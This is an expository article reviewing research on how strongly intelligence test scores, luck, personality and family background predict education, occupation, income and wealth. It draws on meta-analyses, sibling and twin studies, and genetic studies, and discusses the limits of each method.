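The most skilled person might have a skill score of 99.9 and will probably have ordinary luck, say 50, for a total of 98.9. But about 20 people have skill scores within two points of the maximum, and some of them are likely to be very lucky. Someone with a skill score of 99.4 and a luck score of 95 gets a total of 99.3 and wins. With 100,000 contestants, about 2,000 people are that close to the top, so the most skilled person is even less likely to win.

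InvestmentNews reports that the most skilled person in Frank's simulation won 22 percent of contests with 1,000 entrants and 6 percent of those with 100,000. These figures depend on how the scores are drawn. In the simplified version, they are about 28 and 3 percent.

*The Success Paradox* applies the same idea to NASA's selection of 11 astronauts from more than 18,300 applicants in 2017. If luck counted for 5 percent, on average only 1.6 of the 11 would also have been chosen on skill alone.

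In Frank's simulation, luck decides contests only among people who are already extremely skilled. In the simplified version with 1,000 entrants, winners have an average skill score of about 99.7. The simulation therefore can't by itself explain why the top 1 percent of Finnish earners were, on average, only at the 80th percentile of measured ability. Part of the explanation may be that Frank's "skill" includes effort and every kind of talent, so someone can be highly skilled without an exceptional IQ.

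Frank also chose the 2 percent rather than measuring it. Critics dispute how much of the economy consists of winner-take-all markets. A review for the Cato Institute says he offers anecdotes but no real evidence that these markets are spreading, and that technology also opens markets such as publishing to more people. Prospect's *Are you successful—or just lucky?* objects to his reliance on extreme cases. It argues that the important question is whether capable, hardworking people can get far enough to flourish, not whether the very best person becomes chief executive.

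Luck can matter much more in a model where it accumulates. Scientific American's *The Role of Luck in Life Success Is Far Greater* describes a simulation by Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda in which everyone starts with the same capital. Unlucky events halve a person's capital whatever their talent, while lucky events double it if the person is talented enough to use them. After 40 simulated years, the most successful people were usually not the most talented, and many were only slightly above average. This result looks more like the real data on top earners, but it depends heavily on the model's rules. Talent in this model cannot prevent a bad event or earn a steady income, and if it could, the richest people would be more talented.

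## How strongly test scores predict education, occupation, income and wealth

Researchers disagree about how much intelligence matters for success, though they rely on much the same correlations. Schmidt and Hunter called the link between intelligence and career success "larger than most found in psychological research", while Bowles and Gintis wrote that IQ "is just not an important enough determinant of economic success". Strenze quotes both remarks at the start of a 2007 meta-analysis meant to establish how large the correlations are.

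### Strenze's meta-analysis

Strenze included only longitudinal studies, to find out whether test scores predict later success. Most people in a sample had to be under 25 when they took the test and at least 20 when researchers recorded their success, with at least three years in between. Strenze accepted only tests that psychologists generally regard as intelligence tests, which excluded tests of school knowledge. If a paper left out the correlation, Strenze calculated it from the survey's raw data where these were public.

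This search found 49 data sets on intelligence and success. Thirty-six came from the United States and six from Britain, so the results mostly describe English-speaking countries. To keep the largest samples from dominating the averages, Strenze counted every sample of more than 7,000 people as exactly 7,000.

| Outcome | Samples | People | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation | Corrected, better studies only |
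|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 59 | 84,828 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Occupation | 45 | 72,290 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Income | 31 | 58,758 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

In the better studies, people were on average under 19 when tested and over 29 when researchers measured their success. Someone tested at 23 may already have started a career, and someone whose success is measured at 25 may still be in training. Almost two-thirds of the education samples failed this stricter standard, but leaving them out barely changed the results.

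The income correlation of 0.20 is an average of very different results. Strenze estimated that the true correlation could be from about zero to 0.40, depending on the population and the design of the study. In the better studies, this range narrows to 0.10 to 0.35. Smaller samples tended to give higher correlations, perhaps because they were less representative. Without weighting by sample size, the observed average for income would be 0.21 instead of 0.16.

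### How the link changes with age

Test scores say almost nothing about income in the early twenties. The correlation then rises until the late thirties, while the one with occupation is close to its full size by the late twenties. These are Strenze's corrected averages:

| Age when researchers measured success | Occupation | Income |
|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 25–29 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 30–34 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
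| 35–39 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 40–44 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 45–49 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| 50–78 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The 0.01 figure is probably so low because many future high earners are still studying or have just started work at that age. Strenze also sees support here for the "gravitational hypothesis" that people gradually move toward jobs that match their ability. Some psychologists had predicted the opposite, arguing that less able workers can catch up through practice. Strenze thinks this may be true of specific tasks that become automatic, but not of something as complex as building a career.

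The apparent drop in the income correlation after 40 is less certain. Each of the older groups contains only four to seven samples, and the simple averages hardly fall (0.25 in both the late thirties and the early forties, then 0.21 and 0.24). Lang and Kell, in *General Mental Ability and Specific Abilities*, found that tests taken at school still predicted income 51 years later, near the end of people's working lives. But Strenze's data suggest that the correlation peaks at around 0.3, which doesn't support Gottfredson's statement that it rises to about 0.4.

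Test scores can appear to predict income poorly when income is measured too early in adulthood. In the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth that began in 1979, which *The Bell Curve* also used, Strenze found an uncorrected correlation of 0.24 between test scores and income. In its successor, which began in 1997, the correlation was only 0.07, although the correlations with education were nearly identical in the two surveys, at 0.54 and 0.56. The income correlation was lower in the second survey because its members were still young. The oldest had only reached their early twenties when Strenze's data ended.

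Tests taken before about age 10 predict education less well than later tests. The correlation was 0.42 for tests taken at ages 3 to 10, 0.57 at 11 to 15 and 0.61 at 19 to 23. Strenze considered whether young children's scores might be less reliable, but a preliminary check suggested that they are about as stable as older people's. Another possible explanation is that older people's scores partly reflect experiences that also help their careers, such as better schooling. A third is that genes affect scores more strongly as people grow up. The last two explanations have opposite implications for the debate between nature and nurture, and these correlations don't show how much each contributes.

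### Why estimates for income differ

Researchers have published many reviews of this kind. Korous and colleagues (2022) counted fourteen meta-analyses on cognitive ability and socioeconomic status, according to *More than general intelligence*. Three that estimated the link with income directly arrived at different averages:

| Meta-analysis | Result for income | What it combined |
|---|---|---|
| Bowles, Gintis and Osborne (2001) | 0.15 | 65 estimates from 24 studies, adjusted for other predictors |
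| Strenze (2007) | 0.20 | 31 samples, mostly from the general population |
| Ng and colleagues (2005) | 0.27 | 8 studies, mostly of workers in particular organizations or occupations |

The lowest figure is not directly comparable with the others, because Bowles, Gintis and Osborne averaged the effect of intelligence in analyses that also included other predictors of income, which may leave out part of its total effect. Strenze also objects that they counted some samples more than once and mixed longitudinal studies with studies that measured ability and income at the same time.

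The highest figure is more surprising. Workers in a single organization usually vary less in ability than the population does, and this range restriction should lower the correlation. But factors such as region and industry also cause less variation in their pay, which could raise it. Age could be another reason, since Strenze's average of 0.20 includes many people in their twenties, and the result for those aged 30 to 39 is about the same as that of Ng and colleagues or slightly higher. With only eight studies, chance may also have played a part.

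These differences have only a small effect on predicted income. Someone with an IQ of 115 would on average be at the 56th percentile of income if the correlation were 0.15, and at the 61st if it were 0.27. For people in mid-career, a reasonable estimate is between 0.25 and 0.3. This is modest, but the typical correlation in psychological meta-analyses is between 0.2 and 0.3.

### Why the link weakens from school to pay

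Intelligence correlates at 0.56 with education but only 0.20 with income, and Strenze found the same pattern for every other predictor in the meta-analysis. School grades, for example, correlate at 0.53 with education, 0.37 with occupation and 0.09 with income. Income is hard to predict even from education, which was the best predictor of salary that Ng and colleagues found but correlates with it at just 0.29.

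One reason is that ability affects income through several steps, and other influences enter at each one. If ability raised income only by helping people get more education, the expected correlation between ability and income would be the correlation between ability and education (0.56) multiplied by the correlation between education and income (0.29), or about 0.16. This calculation is rough because the two figures come from different populations, but it shows how ability can be strongly correlated with education and only weakly correlated with income.

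Pay also varies a lot within occupations. Strenze cites a correlation of 0.70 between how mentally demanding an occupation is and its typical wage. Among individual workers, the correlation between job complexity and salary is only about 0.30. An able person who becomes a lawyer has entered a well-paid occupation, but might still earn a low salary at a small charity.

Prestigious jobs are not always the best paid. Lang and Kell give the example of judges, who accept a fixed government salary in return for status and security. Some technical jobs, such as diving for oil and gas companies, pay well but have little prestige because few people know they exist. In Lang and Kell's data, cognitive abilities as a group explained their measure of job prestige better than they explained earnings. If able people often choose interesting or respected work over the highest salary, income will understate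 how much their ability helps them get what they want.

Finally, Strenze points out that people can lose a job or an income but not a level of schooling they have completed. A survey taken in a bad year therefore understates how successful a person has been if it records income, but not if it records education.

### Wealth

The economist Jay Zagorsky studied whether intelligent people also become wealthier, using data on 7,403 Americans from the survey that began in 1979, who were roughly 40 to 47 by the end of the period. Macmillan's *Smart and rich?* reports that their test scores correlated with their later income at 0.30. After adjusting for other factors, Zagorsky estimated that each additional IQ point was associated with roughly $200 to $600 more income per year. A 30-point difference would then correspond to about $6,000 to $18,000 a year.

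Zagorsky found no clear link between IQ and wealth after similar adjustments. "Your IQ has really no relationship to your wealth," Zagorsky said in Ohio State University's *You don't have to be smart to be rich, study finds* (2007), adding that very smart people also get into financial difficulty. *The Wilson Quarterly* (2008) reported that each additional year of education beyond a certain point was associated with over $2,200 more in net worth, and divorce with over $28,000 less. Zagorsky suspected that patience, tolerance of risk and the ability to resist social influence explain more of the differences in wealth than intelligence does.

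Zagorsky's statement is stronger than the evidence supports. As with income, adjusting for schooling hides any benefit that comes through longer education. Wealth is also distributed very unequally, which makes a modest effect hard to detect. People in their forties have also had less time to save than those about to retire.

One would still expect the link between ability and wealth to be weak. If income and wealth correlated at 0.5, and ability affected wealth only through income, Zagorsky's correlation of 0.30 between ability and income would give a correlation of 0.15 between ability and wealth. People two standard deviations above the mean in wealth would then have an average IQ of between 104 and 105. High earners who spend everything they earn and people of average ability who inherit a house both weaken the link.

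### General and specific abilities

Most of these results treat intelligence as a single score, which might miss the separate effects of particular abilities, such as spatial reasoning, on people's careers. Many psychologists have assumed that these specific abilities don't matter much. In 1991, Ree and Earles found that adding them to general intelligence (g) increased the explained variation in job performance by only about one percentage point, and summed this up as "not much more than g".

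*More than general intelligence* (2026) examined how well general intelligence (g) and more specific abilities predict education, income and occupational status. It used data from two American youth surveys, with 11,914 people in the first and 7,008 in the second. A statistical model separated their results on ten subtests into g and three abilities independent of it, which were technical ability, speed and a "math-verbal" ability. These specific abilities predicted all three outcomes, and their combined correlation with success was 30 to 57 percent as large as that of g.

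Adding the specific abilities improves the overall prediction only slightly. When predictors are independent of each other, their squared correlations add up. If g correlates with income at 0.30 and the specific abilities correlate with it at 57 percent of that, or 0.17, the combined correlation is √(0.30² + 0.17²), or about 0.345. If the specific abilities correlate at 30 percent of g's value instead, the combined correlation is about 0.31. A test that measured all these abilities separately would therefore still leave most differences in income unexplained.

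Specific abilities matter more for the kind of work people do. Mechanics, metal workers and engineers scored high in technical ability, while lawyers and religious workers scored low. Among men, technical ability was about 80 percent as strongly related to occupation as g was. An older study compared students in the top 1 percent for spatial ability with those in the top 1 percent for math. A third of the spatial group ended their education after high school, compared with 7 percent of the math group, and the spatial group later earned 13 percent less. These students may have differed in g as well, which is why the 2026 paper separated specific abilities from g.

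Lang and Kell show that the importance of general ability (g) also depends on how researchers assign credit. People who do well on a math test tend to have high g, so math ability and g predict much of the same variation in income. The traditional method enters g first and credits it with all the shared variation. With this method, g was the dominant predictor in all but one of their analyses. Relative importance analysis instead divides the shared variation among all the predictors. With this method, specific abilities accounted for most of the explained variation, and g was no more important than some of the individual abilities.

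The first method makes sense if g causes the specific abilities, and the second is more neutral about this. But the second also favors specific abilities because there are three of them and only one general score. If all four got equal shares, the specific abilities would together get 75 percent of the credit. The tests explain the same total variation under either method, so the choice of method doesn't affect how well test scores as a whole predict success.

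### Changes across generations

Strenze's data don't show the growing importance of intelligence that Herrnstein and Murray described. The corrected correlation with education was 0.61 before 1960 and 0.56 after 1989, and the correlation with occupation was 0.44 before 1960 and 0.41 after 1989. The correlation with income rose and fell without a clear trend. Bowles, Gintis and Osborne likewise found no trend between 1960 and 1995.

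There are some signs that the correlation between test scores and occupation has declined over time. Before weighting and correction, the average fell from 0.48 to 0.32. But the four occupation samples from before 1960 contained only 991 people in total, and small samples tended to give high correlations. When Strenze adjusted for people's ages, the uncorrected correlation with occupation still declined, while the one with education rose slightly. Strenze could think of no good reason why intelligence would become more important for education and less important for occupation, and concluded that there had been no consistent change.

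The newer American survey is not yet much help with this question. *More than general intelligence* found weaker sorting into occupations by ability in the younger generation, but it could divide their jobs into only 30 groups, compared with 66 for the older generation. Broader groups hide some differences between jobs, so the sorting would look weaker even if it had not changed.

### Differences between countries

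In Strenze's meta-analysis, the correlations in the United States were not significantly different from those in other Western countries. In the 2012 survey of adults, numeracy had a larger effect on income in the United States than in Norway and Sweden, but that effect is a slope rather than a correlation. Where pay differences are small overall, higher ability brings a smaller increase in pay, even if it predicts people's rank in the income distribution equally well. This could explain at least part of the difference between the United States and Scandinavia.

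Schools and employers may also make the link stronger in some countries. *Occupational Success Across the Lifespan* (2025) followed 4,387 people in Germany, a country missing from Strenze's data on intelligence. Intelligence in late childhood predicted their income and occupational status better than their parents' status did, both when they started work and at about 30 and 40. Education was an even stronger predictor, and adjusting for it removed virtually all of the effect of childhood intelligence at each of these ages.

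Intelligence still mattered in Germany. It was more strongly linked with educational success there than in other countries, so most of its effect seems to come through schooling. German qualifications are often specific to an occupation, which lets employers judge applicants by their certificates. In countries with more general qualifications, such as the United States and Britain, employers may rely more on interviews and tests, so ability could have a larger effect among people with the same education.

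There is much less evidence from poorer countries. Strenze cites a review of about ten studies, mostly from Africa, which concluded that cognitive skills may raise wages even more in poorer countries than in rich ones. A comparison of nearly 100 countries also found that education is more strongly linked to income in less developed ones. Strenze speculates that competition for scarce resources makes ability more valuable. However, the African studies used different methods and sometimes measured skills that may not correspond to intelligence, so it is unclear whether the correlations in this section would be higher or lower in most of the world.

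## Whether higher intelligence causes higher earnings

People with higher test scores earn more on average, but this doesn't prove that raising someone's intelligence would raise their pay. A privileged home could raise both scores and pay, for example through a good school and useful contacts, and scores would then predict income even if intelligence had no effect on it. Genes could produce the same pattern if some of them affected both intelligence and another trait that influences earnings, such as health.

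PsyPost's *Major IQ differences in identical twins linked to schooling* cites extensive research showing that more schooling also raises IQ scores. If researchers test people after some have started college, the scores partly reflect education, which might have raised their pay regardless of their intelligence.

The best test would be an experiment in which researchers raised the intelligence of randomly chosen children and compared their later earnings with those of other children. Nobody can do this, so researchers look for situations that resemble it. They also have to decide whether to estimate the total effect of intelligence, which includes any extra pay that comes from getting more education, or the direct effect, which is what remains among people with the same education.

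### Brothers and sisters

If the sibling with the higher score also tends to earn more, the cause can't be their parents' income or anything else the siblings share. Murray (1998), in *Income Inequality and IQ*, made this comparison with the American youth survey that began in 1979. The sample consisted of full siblings who had lived with both parents until the younger one was at least seven. In 1,074 pairs, one sibling had an IQ of about 90 to 109 and the other scored above or below that range. In 1993, when they were roughly 28 to 36 years old, the siblings in the middle range had median earnings of $22,000. The others differed from them as follows:

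| IQ of the other sibling | Average IQ gap | Average gap in schooling | Median gap in earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 or higher | +21.8 | +1.9 years | +$11,500 |
| 110–119 | +11.8 | +1.3 years | +$4,000 |
| 80–89 | −11.2 | −0.8 years | −$5,000 |
| Below 80 | −21.1 | −1.6 years | −$9,750 |

Using all 2,859 sibling pairs, Murray estimated that each additional IQ point was associated with $453 more in annual earnings. A 15-point difference corresponds to about $6,800, almost 30 percent of the middle-range siblings' average earnings. Some of the earnings difference reflects how much people worked. Siblings with IQs below 80 worked almost ten weeks less per year than their middle-range siblings, mostly because more of them were outside the labor force.

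Murray then analyzed the same people as if they were unrelated, adjusting only for their parents' income, education and occupation. The estimate was $446 per point, almost the same as when he compared siblings. If unmeasured family advantages explained much of the link between IQ and earnings, comparing siblings should have produced a considerably lower estimate.

Economists' worry about family background is more justified for schooling than for earnings. Sanders Korenman and Christopher Winship had made similar comparisons with the same survey, and Murray reprints their results. When they compared siblings, their estimate of the effect of intelligence on earnings fell by about 4 percent, though it had a wide margin of error. Their estimate for years of schooling fell by about a quarter. Murray calls all the changes slight, which is fair for earnings but not for schooling.

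*More than general intelligence*, a newer analysis of this survey, supports the same conclusion. It splits each person's test results into their family's average and their own deviation from it. Family averages predicted occupational status better than differences between siblings did, with standardized effects of 0.53 and 0.40. The paper also reports a substantial gap for education, but not for income, and concludes that measurement error can't explain gaps this large.

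Nordic records allow much larger comparisons. Hegelund, Flensborg-Madsen and colleagues (2019), in *The influence of familial factors*, studied 364,193 Danish men who had at least one full brother and had taken the draft board's test at about 18. Factors that brothers share accounted for an appreciable part of the links between IQ and later achievement. But once the researchers adjusted for other background information, comparing brothers clearly changed the result only for school grades, not for income at age 30. This matches Murray's finding, although 30 is too early to show the full effect of ability on pay.

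Siblings can still differ in health or personality, however, and their family environment can change over time. The Association for Psychological Science's *It Runs in the Family* describes a study of 505,440 Norwegian men in which brothers born one year apart had more similar IQs than brothers born seven years apart. The age gap may matter less for income. *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes* found that the correlation between the earnings of American non-twin siblings fell only slightly as the age gap grew from one year to three.

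Murray also points out that the sibling results do not show that family background is unimportant. Comparing siblings leaves out all differences between rich and poor families, so it can't measure how much those differences matter.

### Identical twins

Identical twins share a home and nearly all their genes, so comparing them also removes most inherited differences in health and personality. Economists have long used twins to estimate how much a year of schooling adds to pay, assuming that identical twins have equal ability. *The co-twin methodology and returns to schooling* (Sandewall, Cesarini and Johannesson, 2014) tested this assumption with data on 890 pairs of Swedish men. The military had tested the men's IQs at about 18, and tax records gave their incomes in 2005, when they were 43 on average.

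Measured ability differed within twin pairs, with scores correlating at 0.82, and the twin with the higher score tended to get more schooling. After adjustment for schooling, he also earned about 7.4 percent more than his brother for each standard deviation of difference in IQ. Across the whole sample, one standard deviation of IQ was associated with about 16 percent more income.

The 7.4 percent is not directly comparable with the 16 percent, because it leaves out any benefit that comes through schooling. A rough calculation can add that benefit back. The differences in IQ and schooling between twins correlated at 0.15, which implies that a twin with an IQ one standard deviation higher had about half a year more schooling. Among twins with the same IQ, each extra year of schooling raised income by an estimated 2.8 percent. Half a year would therefore add about 1.5 percentage points, for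 a total effect of about 9 percent. At first sight, genes and family background account for almost half of the 16 percent.

The twin with the higher score might have done better on the test because he had already had more schooling. Sandewall and colleagues checked this by looking only at pairs in which both twins completed three years of high school and would normally still have been in school when they took the test. The effect of IQ was larger in this group, at about 13 percent per standard deviation. Twins in the same pair could still have taken different high school courses, but the researchers had no data on this.

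It is also unclear why identical twins differ in IQ. One twin may have received less nutrition before birth or had a serious illness as a child, which could affect his health and energy as well as his test score. In the same Swedish data, the twin who was heavier at birth earned slightly more, though that estimate was uncertain. If better early health raises both test scores and pay, even a comparison of identical twins will exaggerate the effect of intelligence.

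### Why noise matters more within families

Twin studies can also make the effect of intelligence look much too small. Every test score contains some random error, and this error makes up a larger share of the difference between twins, who tend to have similar intelligence, than of the difference between strangers.

If a test has a reliability of 0.9 and its scores have a variance of 1 in the population, then 0.1 of that variance is noise. When researchers subtract one person's score from another's, the noise from both scores adds up to a variance of 0.2. The total variance of the difference is 2(1 − c), where c is the correlation between the two people's scores. Siblings' scores correlate at about 0.5, so the total is 1.0 and 80 percent of the variation in their differences is real. For identical twins whose scores correlate at 0.85, the total is only 0.3, of which 0.2 is noise, so only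 a third of the variation is real.

In general, if r is the reliability of the test,

reliability of the difference = (r − c) / (1 − c)

An effect estimated from noisy differences shrinks in proportion to their reliability. If the true effect of one standard deviation of IQ were 15 percent higher pay, researchers would find about 12 percent when comparing these siblings and only 5 percent when comparing these twins. Small changes in the reliability of the test make a big difference for twins:

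| Reliability of the test | Siblings (c = 0.50) | Swedish twins (c = 0.82) | Twins with c = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0 |

Sandewall and colleagues assume a reliability of 0.9 for the Swedish test. Correcting the total effect between twins for measurement error means dividing 9 percent by 0.44, which gives about 20 percent. For the whole sample, it means dividing 16 percent by 0.9, which gives about 18 percent. Measurement error alone could therefore explain why the effect looked so much weaker between twins.

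But the result depends heavily on the assumed reliability. With a reliability of 0.95, the corrected effect would be about 12 percent between twins and 17 percent in the whole sample, which would leave a real role for genes and family background. The correction also magnifies chance errors. The study's estimate of 7.4 percent has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and dividing by 0.44 increases this to more than 11. The correction would also magnify any bias that arose because, for instance, the twin with the higher score was also healthier.

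Sibling studies are a reasonable compromise between these problems. They remove less of the influence of genes, but most of the difference they measure between siblings' scores is real rather than measurement error. If the test had a reliability of 0.9, correcting for this error would raise Murray's estimate from $453 to about $570 per IQ point.

### Comparing siblings' genes

A child inherits a random half of each parent's genes, so chance decides which sibling gets more of the genetic variants linked to a trait. Comparing siblings' genes is closer to the ideal experiment than comparing their test scores, because a childhood illness can't change the genes someone was born with. Researchers add up the estimated effects of many variants to get a polygenic score, then check whether the sibling with the higher score does better in life. *Interaction of family SES with children's genetic propensity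 for cognitive and noncognitive skills* uses this method for educational outcomes, with one score for cognitive skills and another for noncognitive skills.

The largest genetic study of income is *Associations between common genetic variants and income* (Kweon, Burik and colleagues, 2025). It combined data from 12 countries, with an effective sample of 668,288 people of European descent. The researchers found 162 regions of the genome associated with income, each with a small effect. A polygenic score based on their results explained 1 to 5 percent of the variation in income.

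When Kweon and colleagues compared siblings, the genetic score explained about 75 percent less of the variation in income than in the general population. Because explained variation is a squared quantity, the average difference in income associated with the score fell by about half. Kweon and colleagues suggest that parents with these variants may also give their children a better environment, so that in the general population the score partly reflects upbringing. They also suggest that people tend to have children with partners similar to themselves, which makes the variants' effects look larger than they are.

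A polygenic score for income includes any variant associated with income, whether the variant affects reasoning, health, willingness to take risks or a characteristic that employers favor. A score for schooling likewise includes any variant associated with schooling. The genetic correlation between income and education is 0.92, so the two kinds of score reflect mostly the same genetic influences. Neither shows how much of the effect comes from intelligence, so they don't establish that three-quarters of the link between intelligence and income comes from family background.

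An earlier study of 286,301 people in Britain, *Genome-wide analysis identifies molecular systems and 149 genetic loci associated with income*, identified intelligence as one of the traits that probably connect genes to income, partly because 18 of the 24 genes it singled out had known links to intelligence. This supports a causal effect of intelligence on income but doesn't show how large that effect is. Genes linked to intelligence may also affect income in other ways.

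A more direct test would check whether a polygenic score specifically for intelligence predicts differences in earnings between siblings. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues) reports similar sibling comparisons, but for abilities and education up to early adulthood. A test using earnings could still mislead, because some variants that raise intelligence probably also affect other traits that matter for pay.

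### Iodine and lead

Some public health changes have altered children's intelligence without anyone choosing which children would benefit. A lack of iodine during pregnancy can harm a baby's developing brain. When the United States began adding iodine to salt in 1924, children in areas with little natural iodine gained the most. Lead also harms the developing brain, and children living near busy roads breathed in less of it after countries banned leaded gasoline.

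Economists can use changes such as the introduction of iodized salt to estimate the effect of intelligence on pay. They compare people born shortly before and after the change, and check whether earnings rose more in the places that benefited most. Suppose iodized salt raised IQ by 5 points in these places and later earnings by 4 percent. If the whole increase in earnings came from higher IQ, then a 15-point rise in IQ would raise earnings by about 12 percent.

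That condition probably doesn't hold. The body uses iodine to make thyroid hormones, which also affect growth and energy, so people who got enough iodine might have earned more even if their IQs had stayed the same. The problem is more serious for lead, because exposed children are also more likely to be impulsive and inattentive and to get into trouble. If half of the hypothetical 4 percent came from better health or behavior, the effect of 15 IQ points would be only 6 percent.

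These changes also affected many people at once. If everyone in a town becomes more able, they may all become more productive, but they can't all get ahead of each other in competing for the best jobs. Their earnings could rise by more or less than one person would gain from being more intelligent than their neighbors. Natural experiments are good evidence that children's brain development affects their later earnings, but they are less useful for estimating how much of this effect is due to intelligence.

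### How much of the effect runs through school

To estimate how much intelligence raises pay by way of education, one needs to know how much education itself raises pay. The best recent evidence comes from Norway. Widding-Havneraas, Demange and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating returns to education using the genetic lottery*, estimated the effect of an additional year of schooling on earnings between the ages of 34 and 40 in several ways:

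| Comparison | Increase in earnings per year of schooling |
|---|---|
| The whole population, adjusted for family background | 5.9% |
| Siblings | 5.3% |
| Fraternal twins | 4.3% |
| Identical twins | 3.3% |
| People with different genetic variants for schooling | 8.0% |
| Siblings with different genetic variants for schooling | 6.3% |

The last two rows come from a method that uses genes as a natural experiment. People whose polygenic score for schooling was one standard deviation higher had about 0.26 more years of schooling. If they also earned 2 percent more, and only because of the extra schooling, an extra year of schooling would raise earnings by about 8 percent (2 / 0.26).

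This method assumes that the variants affect earnings only through schooling. But the variants probably also affect intelligence, and if intelligence raises pay directly, the method wrongly counts that benefit as an effect of schooling. Widding-Havneraas and colleagues tested for such problems in several ways, but they are hard to rule out completely. The estimate for siblings is also imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 1.5 to 12 percent. The smaller estimates for twins may be too low, because errors in recorded schooling matter more when twins have similar educations.

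In Murray's data, people with IQs about 22 points above their middle-range siblings' got 1.9 more years of schooling, or about 1.3 years per standard deviation. Among the Swedish twins, the difference was about 1.2 years per standard deviation after correcting for noise. If each year of schooling raises pay by 3 to 8 percent, one standard deviation of intelligence would raise pay by roughly 4 to 10 percent through schooling alone. If the total effect of intelligence on pay is around 15 percent, schooling would account for between a quarter and two-thirds of it. The share implied by the Swedish twin study is lower, about a sixth, because the study found only a small benefit from schooling among twins with the same IQ.

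Murray's results for occupations show why it is hard to estimate how much of the advantage of a high IQ comes from college. Siblings with IQs of 120 or higher had jobs that scored 10.9 points higher on a scale of occupational prestige than their middle-range siblings' jobs. The gap was only 3.4 points when neither sibling had a college degree, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from college, but it was still 7.6 points when both had one. Both comparisons are small (21 and 32 pairs) and involve unusual people. Someone with a very high IQ who doesn't finish college may have other problems that hold back their career, while someone with an average IQ who does finish is probably more persistent than most.

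The share of the effect that education accounts for may also differ between countries. In the German data of *Occupational Success Across the Lifespan*, adjusting for education removed virtually all of the effect of childhood intelligence on income and occupational status.

### The plausible size of the effect

Higher intelligence very probably raises earnings. Test scores still predict income when researchers compare siblings, and the link weakens much less than it would if family background were the main cause. The remaining doubt is mostly about traits that differ between siblings, such as health and persistence.

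A reasonable estimate for Sweden is that an extra standard deviation of intelligence raises a man's earnings by 10 to 18 percent, including the gain that comes through schooling. The effect is probably larger in the United States, where pay is less equal. Murray's sibling estimate of almost 30 percent is probably near the top of the plausible range, because siblings may differ in other traits that help them find and keep work.

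An effect of this size is worth a lot of money over a career, but it does little to predict how any particular person will do. Among the Swedish twins, differences in IQ and schooling together explained only about 2 percent of the differences in income between brothers. Measurement error lowers this figure, but much of the remaining difference must come from things that can differ even between people with the same genes and parents.

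## What personality and family background add

Pay is 10 to 18 percent higher for each standard deviation of intelligence, which leaves most differences in income unexplained. People with the same test scores can differ in how hard they work, how well they cope with stress and how much their parents earned. Researchers disagree about how much these differences matter compared with intelligence, partly because people solve problems on intelligence tests but describe themselves on most personality tests.

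### Predictors side by side

Strenze collected average correlations with income from several meta-analyses. The personality figures come from Ng and colleagues, so they are best compared with the 0.27 that the same study found for intelligence. The family background figures come from Strenze's own meta-analysis and are best compared with its correlation for intelligence, 0.20.

| Predictor | Correlation with income | Expected income percentile at one standard deviation above the mean |
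|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (Ng and colleagues) | 0.27 | 61st |
| Intelligence (Strenze) | 0.20 | 58th |
| Parents' income | 0.20 | 58th |
| Father's occupation | 0.19 | 58th |
| Father's education | 0.17 | 57th |
| Mother's education | 0.13 | 55th |
| Extraversion | 0.10 | 54th |
| Conscientiousness | 0.07 | 53rd |
| Neuroticism | −0.12 | 45th |

Intelligence predicts income about as well as the best measure of family background and clearly better than any personality trait. Conscientiousness, the tendency to be organized, hardworking and dependable, is a surprisingly weak predictor. Neuroticism, the tendency to worry and get upset easily, predicts income best of the three traits compared.

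Comparing intelligence with one personality trait at a time is a little unfair, though, because personality consists of several mostly separate traits. If the three traits in the table were unrelated to each other, their combined correlation with income would be √(0.10² + 0.07² + 0.12²), or 0.17. Measures of family background overlap much more, since parents with high incomes usually have good jobs and more schooling too. An index combining these measures correlates with income at only 0.18.

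Intelligence and personality are also nearly unrelated, according to the review *Stronger Together*. The main exception is openness to experience, which includes curiosity and an interest in ideas. Personality should therefore improve a prediction that already uses intelligence, a property called incremental validity. If the traits' combined correlation of 0.17 were independent of intelligence, adding them would raise the correlation from 0.27 to about 0.32.

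### Problems with self-description

Most large surveys measure the "Big Five" traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism). They often use only two or three questions per trait. *The claim that personality is more important than intelligence* (Zisman and Ganzach, 2022) analyzed surveys in which the average reliability of these short scales was between 0.61 and 0.74. The US military's entrance test has a reliability of 0.92.

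Researchers can correct for low reliability, but not for people who consistently misjudge themselves. A disorganized person can agree that they are organized, and will probably agree again next year. Vocabulary tests avoid this problem because believing that you know a lot of words doesn't raise your score. Zisman and Ganzach, who argue that intelligence is the better predictor, accept that their results may partly reflect how hard it is to assess personality from self-descriptions. They note that interviews and ratings by colleagues predict success at work better than self-described traits.

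A trait can also help in one job and hurt in another. Agreeableness may be useful to a nurse but a disadvantage for someone who negotiates contracts. Its average correlation with pay could then be close to zero even though it matters in both jobs.

The Big Five personality traits may leave out some of the traits that matter most. Psychologists derived them from the words people use to describe each other. Stankov (2023) argues in *Intelligence, Personality, and the Prediction of Life Outcomes* that antisocial behavior and people's confidence in their own abilities also affect performance, and that the Big Five do not capture them well.

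### What psychologists could tell from an interview

The Swedish military avoided some of these problems by having psychologists do the rating. A certified psychologist interviewed each conscript for 25 minutes about a fixed set of topics, then gave him a single score from 1 to 9 for noncognitive ability. The score reflected social maturity, perseverance, initiative, and tolerance of stress. The interview was also meant to identify men who could not function in a group.

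Lindqvist and Vestman compared these ratings with the men's later careers. Men who were unemployed or had low earnings tended to lack noncognitive rather than cognitive ability. Cognitive ability was the stronger predictor of wages among skilled workers and of earnings above the median. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that noncognitive ability was valuable in every kind of job, particularly for managers, while cognitive ability was valuable only in qualified occupations.

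This fits Gottfredson's argument that intelligence matters more in complex jobs. A warehouse worker who learns slowly can still do well by being reliable and getting along with the team, but a quick learner who often misses shifts will probably lose the job. An engineer needs to be reliable too, but also has to solve difficult problems. A single average correlation doesn't show this difference between the bottom and the upper half of the labor market.

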